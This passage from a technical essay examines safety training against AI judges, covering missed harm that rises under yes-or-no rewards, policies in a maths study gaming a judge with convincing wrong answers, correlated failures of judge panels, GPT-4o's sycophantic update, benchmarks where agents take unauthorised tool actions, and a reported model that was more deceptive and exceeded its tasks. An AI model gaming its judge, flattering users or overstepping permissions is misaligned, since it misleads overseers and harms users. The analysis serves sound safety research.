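Now suppose that training leaves 60 harmful responses and the judge passes 20. The share has risen to 33%, and the amount has doubled to 2%. Lee and colleagues call this increase in the amount of missed harm "escape". In both cases the share rises and the total number of harmful responses falls, so only the amount distinguishes them.

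The protocol compares the amount of missed harm in the first 50 steps with the amount in the second half of training. If the 95% confidence interval for the change is entirely below zero, the reward passes. If it is entirely above zero, the developer should change the judge or the form of the reward. If it includes zero, people have to read the responses before anyone decides. Lee and colleagues had fixed only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from their study, so another team would need to test the protocol on new runs.

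### Probabilities and yes-or-no rewards

With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs according to Qwen3Guard, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. According to gpt-oss-120b, it fell in 10 of the 11. Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on a yes-or-no version of the same judge, which gave a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. These are the results for two runs of each kind on Llama, from the first 50 steps to the second half of training:

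| Reward | Harmful responses | Share confidently passed | Amount of passed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% to 3.0% | 14.3% to 18.1% | 1.48% to 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% to 4.0% | 12.5% to 32.1% | 1.74% to 1.30% |
| Yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% to 16.5% | 14.1% to 23.9% | 2.41% to 3.93% |
| Yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% to 12.4% | 10.3% to 30.2% | 2.00% to 3.74% |

In the first probability run, passed harm fell by 64% and all other harm by 72%, so training reduced both almost equally. In the second, passed harm fell by only 25% and other harm by 78%. The reduction in passed harm can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed.

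The yes-or-no reward increased passed harm by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, and both increases were significant. In the second run, total harm fell by more than a third while passed harm nearly doubled. These increases in passed harm would have been hard to see in the benchmark results. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 28.7% for the original Llama to 16.3% and 16.7%. On StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, the harm score rose slightly, from 0.018 to 0.021 and 0.022.

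One likely reason for the difference is that the yes-or-no reward produces more ties. Suppose seven of eight responses are refusals with p = 0.01 and the eighth is a harmful response with p = 0.06, which Jev confidently classifies as safe. Under the probability reward, the refusals earn 0.99 and the harmful response earns 0.94, so GRPO makes the harmful response less likely. Under the yes-or-no reward, all eight earn 1 and GRPO makes no update. Lee and colleagues found such ties in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70 to 75% under the probability reward.

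They also suggest that yes-or-no rewards cause oversized updates in the remaining groups because rewards vary more within them. This explanation is less convincing because they report normalising rewards within each group, which usually removes differences in scale.

Passed harm increased much more on medical and mental-health prompts than on others. Under the yes-or-no reward, it rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on these prompts. On all other prompts it rose by just over 1 point, which was not significant. Dangerous health advice can look like ordinary advice, so a judge might well miss it more often. But health prompts were only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so the other prompts accounted for most of the overall increase. Lee and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no significant change on health prompts.

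A harmful answer to an ordinary question would not appear in any of these figures, because both measures count only responses to harmful prompts. The reward also had no term for harm on ordinary prompts, where it penalised refusals and, in some runs, rewarded helpfulness. The laundry answer could therefore have earned nearly full reward, as with the rubric that Latif and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3Guard judge every response in each run, so a developer with similar records could also calculate the amount of passed harm on ordinary prompts.

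The helpfulness term was still useful. Llama trained with the probability reward alone won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model on general instructions. With the helpfulness term added, it won 59% and 53%, and HarmBench attacks succeeded only 1.7% and 3.3% of the time. The model still refused too many borderline requests.

### When the reference judges disagree

Lee and colleagues repeated the probability experiment with WildGuard, the open safety classifier, instead of Jev. As measured by Qwen3Guard, harmful responses fell from about 9% to 0.4% in one run and from 10% to 0.6% in the other, and passed harm stayed near 0.2% in both.

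According to gpt-oss-120b's labels, passed harm rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind this significant increase began with a refusal and then provided what the user had asked for. Of 310 such responses late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. Both trained models scored worse on StrongREJECT than the original Llama (0.046 and 0.031, compared with 0.018), which supports gpt-oss-120b's labels. No person checked these responses, so the evidence for escape comes only from automated judges.

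A developer who had used only Qwen3Guard would have seen harm almost disappear. If the policy learns a style that the training judge accepts, a reference judge that accepts the same style can't detect the problem. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend two reference judges, and they send a run to human readers if the second judge finds a significant increase. Using two judges only helps if they make different mistakes.

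### How much a second filter adds

Suppose a developer adds Llama-Guard-3, another open safety classifier, as a second filter after Jev. At a threshold that sends the same proportion of responses to a stronger judge, Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest. If its errors were independent of Jev's, the two filters together would confidently miss

$$0.112\times0.109\approx 1.2\%$$

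of harmful responses, or about three out of 267. In fact, Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 that Jev missed, which leaves 5.6%. The second filter removes half of the confident misses instead of nearly nine-tenths. WildGuard did about the same, sharing 16 of the 30. Even 5.6% assumes that something catches the other 15, and some of those may only have been uncertain cases for Llama-Guard-3, which the stronger judge would still have to recognise as harmful.

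Such overlap also occurs outside safety. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models grade the same 5,003 items as Jev, including essays and chatbot replies. On the items where Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models repeated its mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies made these mistakes too. Combining Jev with another judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the thresholds.

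*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much a larger panel helps. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine language models and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the test, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. By the same formula, adding more judges with this correlation could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available judges, which were worth 3.51. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

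A second filter is still useful if it takes little compute, because it halves the confident misses. A developer should estimate the gain by counting the misses the two filters share on labelled responses, since multiplying their error rates makes the pair look more than four times as good as it is. Selection can also undo some of the improvement. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that choosing the highest-reward response among those that pass a filter can make the remaining unsafe ones more common, by the same process as in the previous section's calculation.

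### What human readers found

In the final stage, two annotators independently labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained on Jev's probability. Sixty of these were responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial. In their final labels, the annotators judged only eight of the 60 harmful (13.3%, confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe, the definition used for the two measures, they judged 11.1% harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstate the level of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

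If the judges overstated passed harm by the same factor throughout training, it still fell. The audit covered only the end of training, so it can't confirm that the factor was constant.

People also found harm that Qwen3Guard had missed. Ten confidently passed responses had a final label of harmful, so two of them must have come from the group that both automated judges rated safe. The weighted rate of harm in that group was 0.1%, because most of the responses it represents are refusals. The two harmful responses make up 2.4% of the 83 sampled responses that weren't refusals. Any count based on the reference judge's verdicts would miss such responses, which could be about as common as genuine harm among the responses that judge flagged. This comparison is rough because it is based on only four harmful responses.

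Lee and colleagues then gave the same responses to stronger judges. Of the ten confident misses, gpt-4o-mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. This suggests that a more capable judge may not solve the problem, but ten responses are too few to estimate how often it would catch such misses. A judge that catches 39% of them would catch at most one out of ten about 5% of the time.

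The labels are also uncertain. The annotators' agreement was 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they did not both call any of the ten confident misses harmful. The stronger judges may therefore have disagreed with one annotator about borderline responses rather than missed obvious dangers. The annotators were given written guidelines on hazards but answered one broad question, "Is the response harmful?" Kakkar and colleagues reached much higher agreement with narrow categories and annotators who had passed a screening test, so a future audit could ask about specific dangers and use specialists for medical or chemical advice.

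The policies in this study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues trained small add-on adapters instead of all the weights. They used one training algorithm and two seeds for each main condition, and tested the yes-or-no version of Jev only on Llama. Four probability runs required human review under the protocol, but two of them had no audit. In one Llama run that used gpt-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200, then rose to 7.7% at step 300. A developer who tests only the final model could miss such swings.

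### Training in which missed errors grew

The fall in missed harm under Jev's probability does not mean that probability rewards are always safe. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with GRPO, using a frozen language model as the judge. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its estimated probability that the solution was right.

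When a policy with 0.5 billion parameters trained against a judge with 3 billion, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The share of final answers that were both wrong and accepted therefore rose from at most 57%, the judge's initial acceptance rate, to at least 66%, which is escape in Lee and colleagues' terms.

The accepted mistakes looked like ordinary solutions. For example, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

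Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training generally ended up accepting fewer wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69 across 12 combinations of policy and judge). With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of wrong answers before training and 47% later in training, while the 3-billion-parameter judge's rate rose from 27% to 86%. A larger 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by about 5 percentage points when Wang rewarded true correctness, so that policy could have learned from a better reward.

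The contrast with Jev probably arises because a policy can almost always refuse a harmful request and earn nearly full reward. A small model that can't solve a mathematics problem has no equally easy honest option, so the best way to increase its reward is to make its wrong answers more convincing. If so, missed harm is most likely to grow where refusing earns little and a good answer is difficult, as with medical advice. Neither study tested this directly. Wang also trained without a KL penalty, while Lee and colleagues used a weak one.

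The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety training with a yes-or-no judge and shows how much the result can depend on which judge measures it. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3Guard as the judge. When the reward was 1 for a safe response and 0 for any other, the policy reached nearly perfect safety by refusing 96.6% of the time. The team then tried rewarding helpfulness, with a large penalty for unsafe responses and a smaller one for refusals. A harmful response that Qwen3Guard missed would keep its full helpfulness score.

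To avoid crediting the policy for exploiting the judge, the team measured safety with two others. These are the results on harmful prompts for the version that answers without writing out its reasoning:

| Evaluator | Unsafe before training | Unsafe after training |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 35.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.5% | 13.5% |

Both evaluators measured a large improvement, but Qwen3-235B flagged seven times as much remaining harm as the other. Some of the gap may be harm that both guard classifiers miss, and some may come from Qwen3-235B applying a stricter standard, since it also flagged more harm before training. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much each contributes. The team had also dropped every prompt whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe. If Qwen3Guard made those judgments and missed the same hazard in all eight responses, the prompt would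 have been dropped as safe.

Another option is to base the reward on pairwise comparisons instead of individual scores. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* and suggest that it could reduce reward hacking.

### Reading the responses that training selects

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT makes reward hacking easier to control because developers can monitor the selected samples. They have good reason to think so, since RAFT trains on those samples. Reading a few dozen selected responses would have exposed the empty pleasantries in the online RRHF run, but rare harm is much harder to find.

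If a fraction h of the selected responses is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain no harm is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$h=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

As in the earlier tests of reward models, finding no harm in 300 responses therefore shows only that the rate of harmful responses is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Each round of RAFT in Dong and colleagues' experiments selected 2,048 responses, so at that rate a round could contain about 20 harmful ones. With 32 samples per prompt, training took 10 to 12 rounds, so the total could exceed 200.

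The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every harm. This is how many responses a person would have to read for a 95% chance of noticing at least one harmful response:

| Harmful responses among those selected | Reader recognises every harm | Reader recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Detecting a trend takes even more reading. A developer would need to read about 4,700 responses from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. At three minutes per response, that would take about 470 hours. Lee and colleagues could measure changes of this size because automated judges labelled about 5,000 responses to harmful prompts from the early period and 15,000 from the later one.

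Dong and colleagues measured reward, fluency and variety, and tested which model's responses were preferred on 100 prompts. If 1% of responses were harmful, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the sample included a harmful response, comparing which answer is better might not reveal the harm.

Monitoring is therefore a good way to catch obvious or widespread reward hacking, but it is a weak defence against rare harm if the reader chooses responses at random. Choosing them deliberately finds more harm for the same amount of reading. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, eight of 60 responses on which the two automated judges disagreed were harmful according to the final labels. If one response in 500 were harmful, a reader would need to read about 4,000 random responses to find eight. The highest-scoring responses are also worth reading, because harmful responses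 that the reward model overrates are concentrated among them.

Reviewers should still read some responses that every judge considers safe, just as some of the labelling budget should go to them, and specialists should read those on subjects such as medicine and household chemicals. Developers should also record how they chose each response and weight the results accordingly, as Lee and colleagues did, because the harm rate among deliberately chosen responses is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole training set.

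## Deciding whether the fine-tuned model is fit for release

The scores that training raised are poor evidence for deciding whether to release the policy to users. If the reward model rated agreeable but dangerous answers highly, the trained policy will score well on that reward model and on any other test built on the same labels, written rules or user ratings. A good result on such a test confirms only that training raised the reward.

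Developers can repeat the mistake when they choose which version to release. They often train several candidate models and release one. If they rewarded answers users liked during training and then pick the candidate users like best, they are doing best-of-N sampling on whole models instead of responses. OpenAI did something close to this in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its own account of the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also included more recent data and changes to memory.

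The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes. Like the laundry answer, a warm reply to someone in the middle of a delusion is easy to miss because it need not contain any forbidden instructions.

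OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which used fixed sets of prompts, generally had good results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' comments and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

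*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose this version. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company narrowed many candidates to the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores and ran A/B tests on them. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

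The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI describes that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. They also report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer should therefore run any new test on the fallback model too.

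### How much OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI could establish some of this from its own records, including the new reward signal, the missing test, the testers' doubts and the decision to launch. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is less certain, and OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

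OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But neither of OpenAI's statements describes an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs ratings, so it is unknown how much each change contributed to the problem.

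OpenAI suggested that changes which looked beneficial individually caused trouble when combined, which is plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer starts with a reward 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.4. The candid answer is still 0.6 ahead after any one change and 0.2 ahead after any two, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the two answers start with equal probabilities, the ideal policy is about 400 times as likely to give the candid answer after one change, but about seven times as likely to give the flattering answer after all three. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this, so the developer has to test the combined model.

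### Harm to users, and the tests that came later

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits when the article appeared in November 2025. The April update cannot have caused all of these cases, because it was available for only a few days. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the update. A newspaper investigation also cannot establish what would have happened to these people without the chatbot, but it is strong evidence that a release review should test for excessive validation as a harm.

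An A/B test is unlikely to reveal such harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, but only about seven in a test with 10,000 participants. Even if the new version harmed all seven, the average rating would hardly change, and a person whose delusion the model had just confirmed might well give it a thumbs-up.

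After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight for hands-on testing, an optional trial phase for volunteers and clearer notes on known limitations. Some of the tests took longer. OpenAI had said in May 2025 that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process, and GPT-5 came out in August without a test for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results of running new tests on the August model afterwards, alongside those for an October update. The scores are the share of responses that an automated grader did not judge to break OpenAI's policies:

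| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |

The August model did far worse on the risks it had not been tested for before release. The gap overstates the problem in ordinary use, because OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly.

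The October scores may also be too high because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations to train the model and to track its performance. On the automated test, failures fell by about 90% between August and October. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared responses to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o. The conversations and baselines differ, but OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the first GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The older baseline therefore doesn't explain why the clinicians saw a smaller improvement. The clinicians' judgement is more independent of the training signal, although the wider group of clinicians also helped to write ideal responses.

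OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

### Experts and whole conversations

A release review needs specialists as much as labelling does, because new prompts don't help if the graders miss the same problems as the original labellers. Several experts should read each serious case and record their disagreements, since the clinicians in OpenAI's study agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time.

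Testers also miss some hazards when they ask only one question per conversation. The laundry answer, for example, was dangerous only because of earlier advice in the same conversation. Sycophancy can develop over several turns, as a user repeats a request or pushes back.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 500 scenarios in which a language model plays the user. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies, and the simulated user adapts to what the assistant says. In one of the paper's illustrations, a team lead wants to complain that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the assistant first says the delay doesn't prove intent, it should not change its mind just because the user insists, but it should if the user produces a message in which the colleague admits it. A test that counted every change of mind as sycophancy would also penalise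 the assistant for accepting that evidence.

A separate score measures whether the assistant acknowledges the user's feelings without exaggerating them or taking over the decision. It is needed because the easiest way to reduce sycophancy may be to make a model cold. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the eight models they tested either gave in under sustained pressure or, when told to put accuracy first, became dismissive. The failure rates don't represent normal use, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and generally kept the one that had made another model fail. Language models also played the users and graded the replies.

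### Harm spread over a sequence of actions

When a model can use tools, even a full transcript of the conversation may not show the harm. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find and summarise a confidential finance report, which company policy allows. Later the employee asks it to send the report to an outside consultant, claiming that a manager has approved it. If no valid approval exists, sending the file is a breach, however careful the assistant's final message sounds.

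*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from situations like this. The benchmark has 35 scenarios in seven domains, including finance, customer service and software operations, and 22 types of attack. Each scenario specifies the files, permissions, tools and policies. A simulated user adapts its requests to the assistant's replies, while the software records every tool call and its effects. The interactions last 14.7 turns on average, and each ends in one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or no conclusive result, for example because a tool failed. Automatic checks of permissions and actions come first, then language models judge what the checks can't settle, and people review the doubtful cases.

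To combine safety with usefulness, Asif and colleagues calculate

$$\text{score}=100\sqrt{b\,(1-u)}$$

where b is the share of legitimate tasks that the model completes and u is the share of attacks that end in an unsafe action. These are the results for six of the 13 models, with the unsafe rate when the interaction stops after one turn and when it runs in full:

| Model | Unsafe, one turn | Unsafe, full interaction | Legitimate tasks completed | Combined score |
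|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 2% | 94% | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 72% | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 7% | 97% | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 22% | 84% | 80.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 41% | 69% | 63.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 58% | 61% | 50.6 |

A one-turn test would have missed most of the unsafe actions for every model here. An early refusal did not guarantee safety either, since GPT-4o abandoned more than a quarter of its initial refusals later in the interaction. The combined score is a poor basis for a release decision, because Llama-3.3-70B scores well above Claude Opus 4.6 even though it took unsafe actions more often.

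Reading only the final response missed 22% of the unsafe completions and 18% of the over-refusals, measured against the labels from the full procedure. Combining the automatic checks with language model judges cut these misses to 3% and 4%.

Running each scenario once isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of the scenario and attack combinations on a single run and 11% at least once in ten runs. If every combination had the same 3% risk of failure, about 26% would have failed at least once. So the failures must cluster in particular combinations, which a developer can look for and fix.

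Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. For Llama-3.3-70B, they report safe completion on 97% of legitimate tasks and over-refusal on 10%, but these are separate outcomes, so the total can't exceed 100%. Their curve of when failures occur shows none in the first four turns, although the table above shows that several models had already failed after one turn. The curve is based on only 16 unsafe interactions. The general increase in failures with longer interactions is more convincing than any single figure because it appears in all 13 models. The benchmark does not test why the models fail, so it can't show whether training with a reward model caused the failures.

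### When the results conflict

OpenAI's offline and A/B tests supported launching the April update, but some of its expert testers had doubts. Counting the tests on each side is a bad way to settle such a conflict, because a test that can't detect a problem provides no evidence of whether the problem exists.

A good A/B test result can even make an update more suspect. Suppose that one update in ten is harmfully sycophantic and that, because people like flattery, a sycophantic update wins its A/B test 80% of the time and a good one 50% of the time. These numbers are invented, but with them a win raises the chance that the update is sycophantic from 10% to 15%. If expert testers have doubts about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of good ones, then their doubts about an update that won its test raise the chance further, to 52%. OpenAI could not have known such figures in advance, but it could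 have delayed the launch and written a sycophancy test.

Before seeing any results, the developer should decide which tests the model must pass to be released, however well it scores on the others. If an expert raises a concern that no test covers, the developer should delay the release until someone has tried to reproduce the problem. In the example, this rule would delay one good update in ten.

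OpenAI faced a conflict of this kind with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model, planned for October, after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to going beyond its authorised tasks. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and that OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause of the regression.

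### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people are exposed to a harm that tests missed. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of them for a week, it would still have exposed five million people, but it might have received the same kinds of complaints before the update reached everyone else.

The size of each stage should depend on how rare the harm is. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the new model would harm one in ten of those users, the sample needs about 43,000 users for the same chance of including someone the model harms. Volunteers for an early trial may be unusually confident users, so a trial like the one OpenAI promised can't replace a random sample.

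Releasing the model to small groups first helps only if the developer looks for harm among those users. OpenAI's A/B test was already a kind of staged release, but it measured ratings and usage. At each stage, people should also read complaints and a sample of conversations, with privacy safeguards. The developer should decide in advance which findings would stop the rollout.

### Filters on the deployed model

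After release, a developer can still filter responses with a safety judge that checks conversations as they happen. This doesn't change what the policy has learned, but it can stop some harmful responses from reaching users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system reads each response together with the user's prompt, because some responses look harmless on their own. A first check, which takes little compute and reuses the model's internal activity, covers all traffic. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second check that takes more compute. The system was over 40 times cheaper to run than a single large classifier used for everything.

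When Anthropic ran the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. For a service with ten million requests a day, flags would fall from 38,000 to 5,000 a day. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the filter, no single method got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Expert testers did so against an earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort. These are Anthropic's own results and cover a narrow set of extreme harms, so they provide little evidence about bad medical advice or sycophancy.

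Filters for broader kinds of harm usually raise more false alarms. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, a prompt filter that wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven test sets. School mathematics and code, where it made no such errors, lower that average. On Alpaca, a collection of general instructions closer to everyday use, it wrongly flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the underlying model.

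When a harm is rare, even a 1.5% false-positive rate can make most of a filter's alarms wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives 0.88% as the rate of harassment in production traffic. If a filter catches 90% of harassment and wrongly flags 1.5% of everything else, about 35% of its alarms are correct. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same error rates, fewer than one alarm in 150 would be correct.

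Blocking is also the wrong reaction to some correct alarms. A person who mentions suicide, for example, needs a good response. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available filter that returns only a yes or a no, even though the paper classes self-harm support and hate speech as subjects that depend on context and carry a high risk of false positives. Instead of blocking some sensitive conversations, OpenAI redirects them to models that handle them more safely, so a false alarm inconveniences the user much less than a refusal would.

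The filter should also be trained on different data from the reward model, because even the separate filters tested alongside Jev missed about half of the cases that Jev confidently missed.
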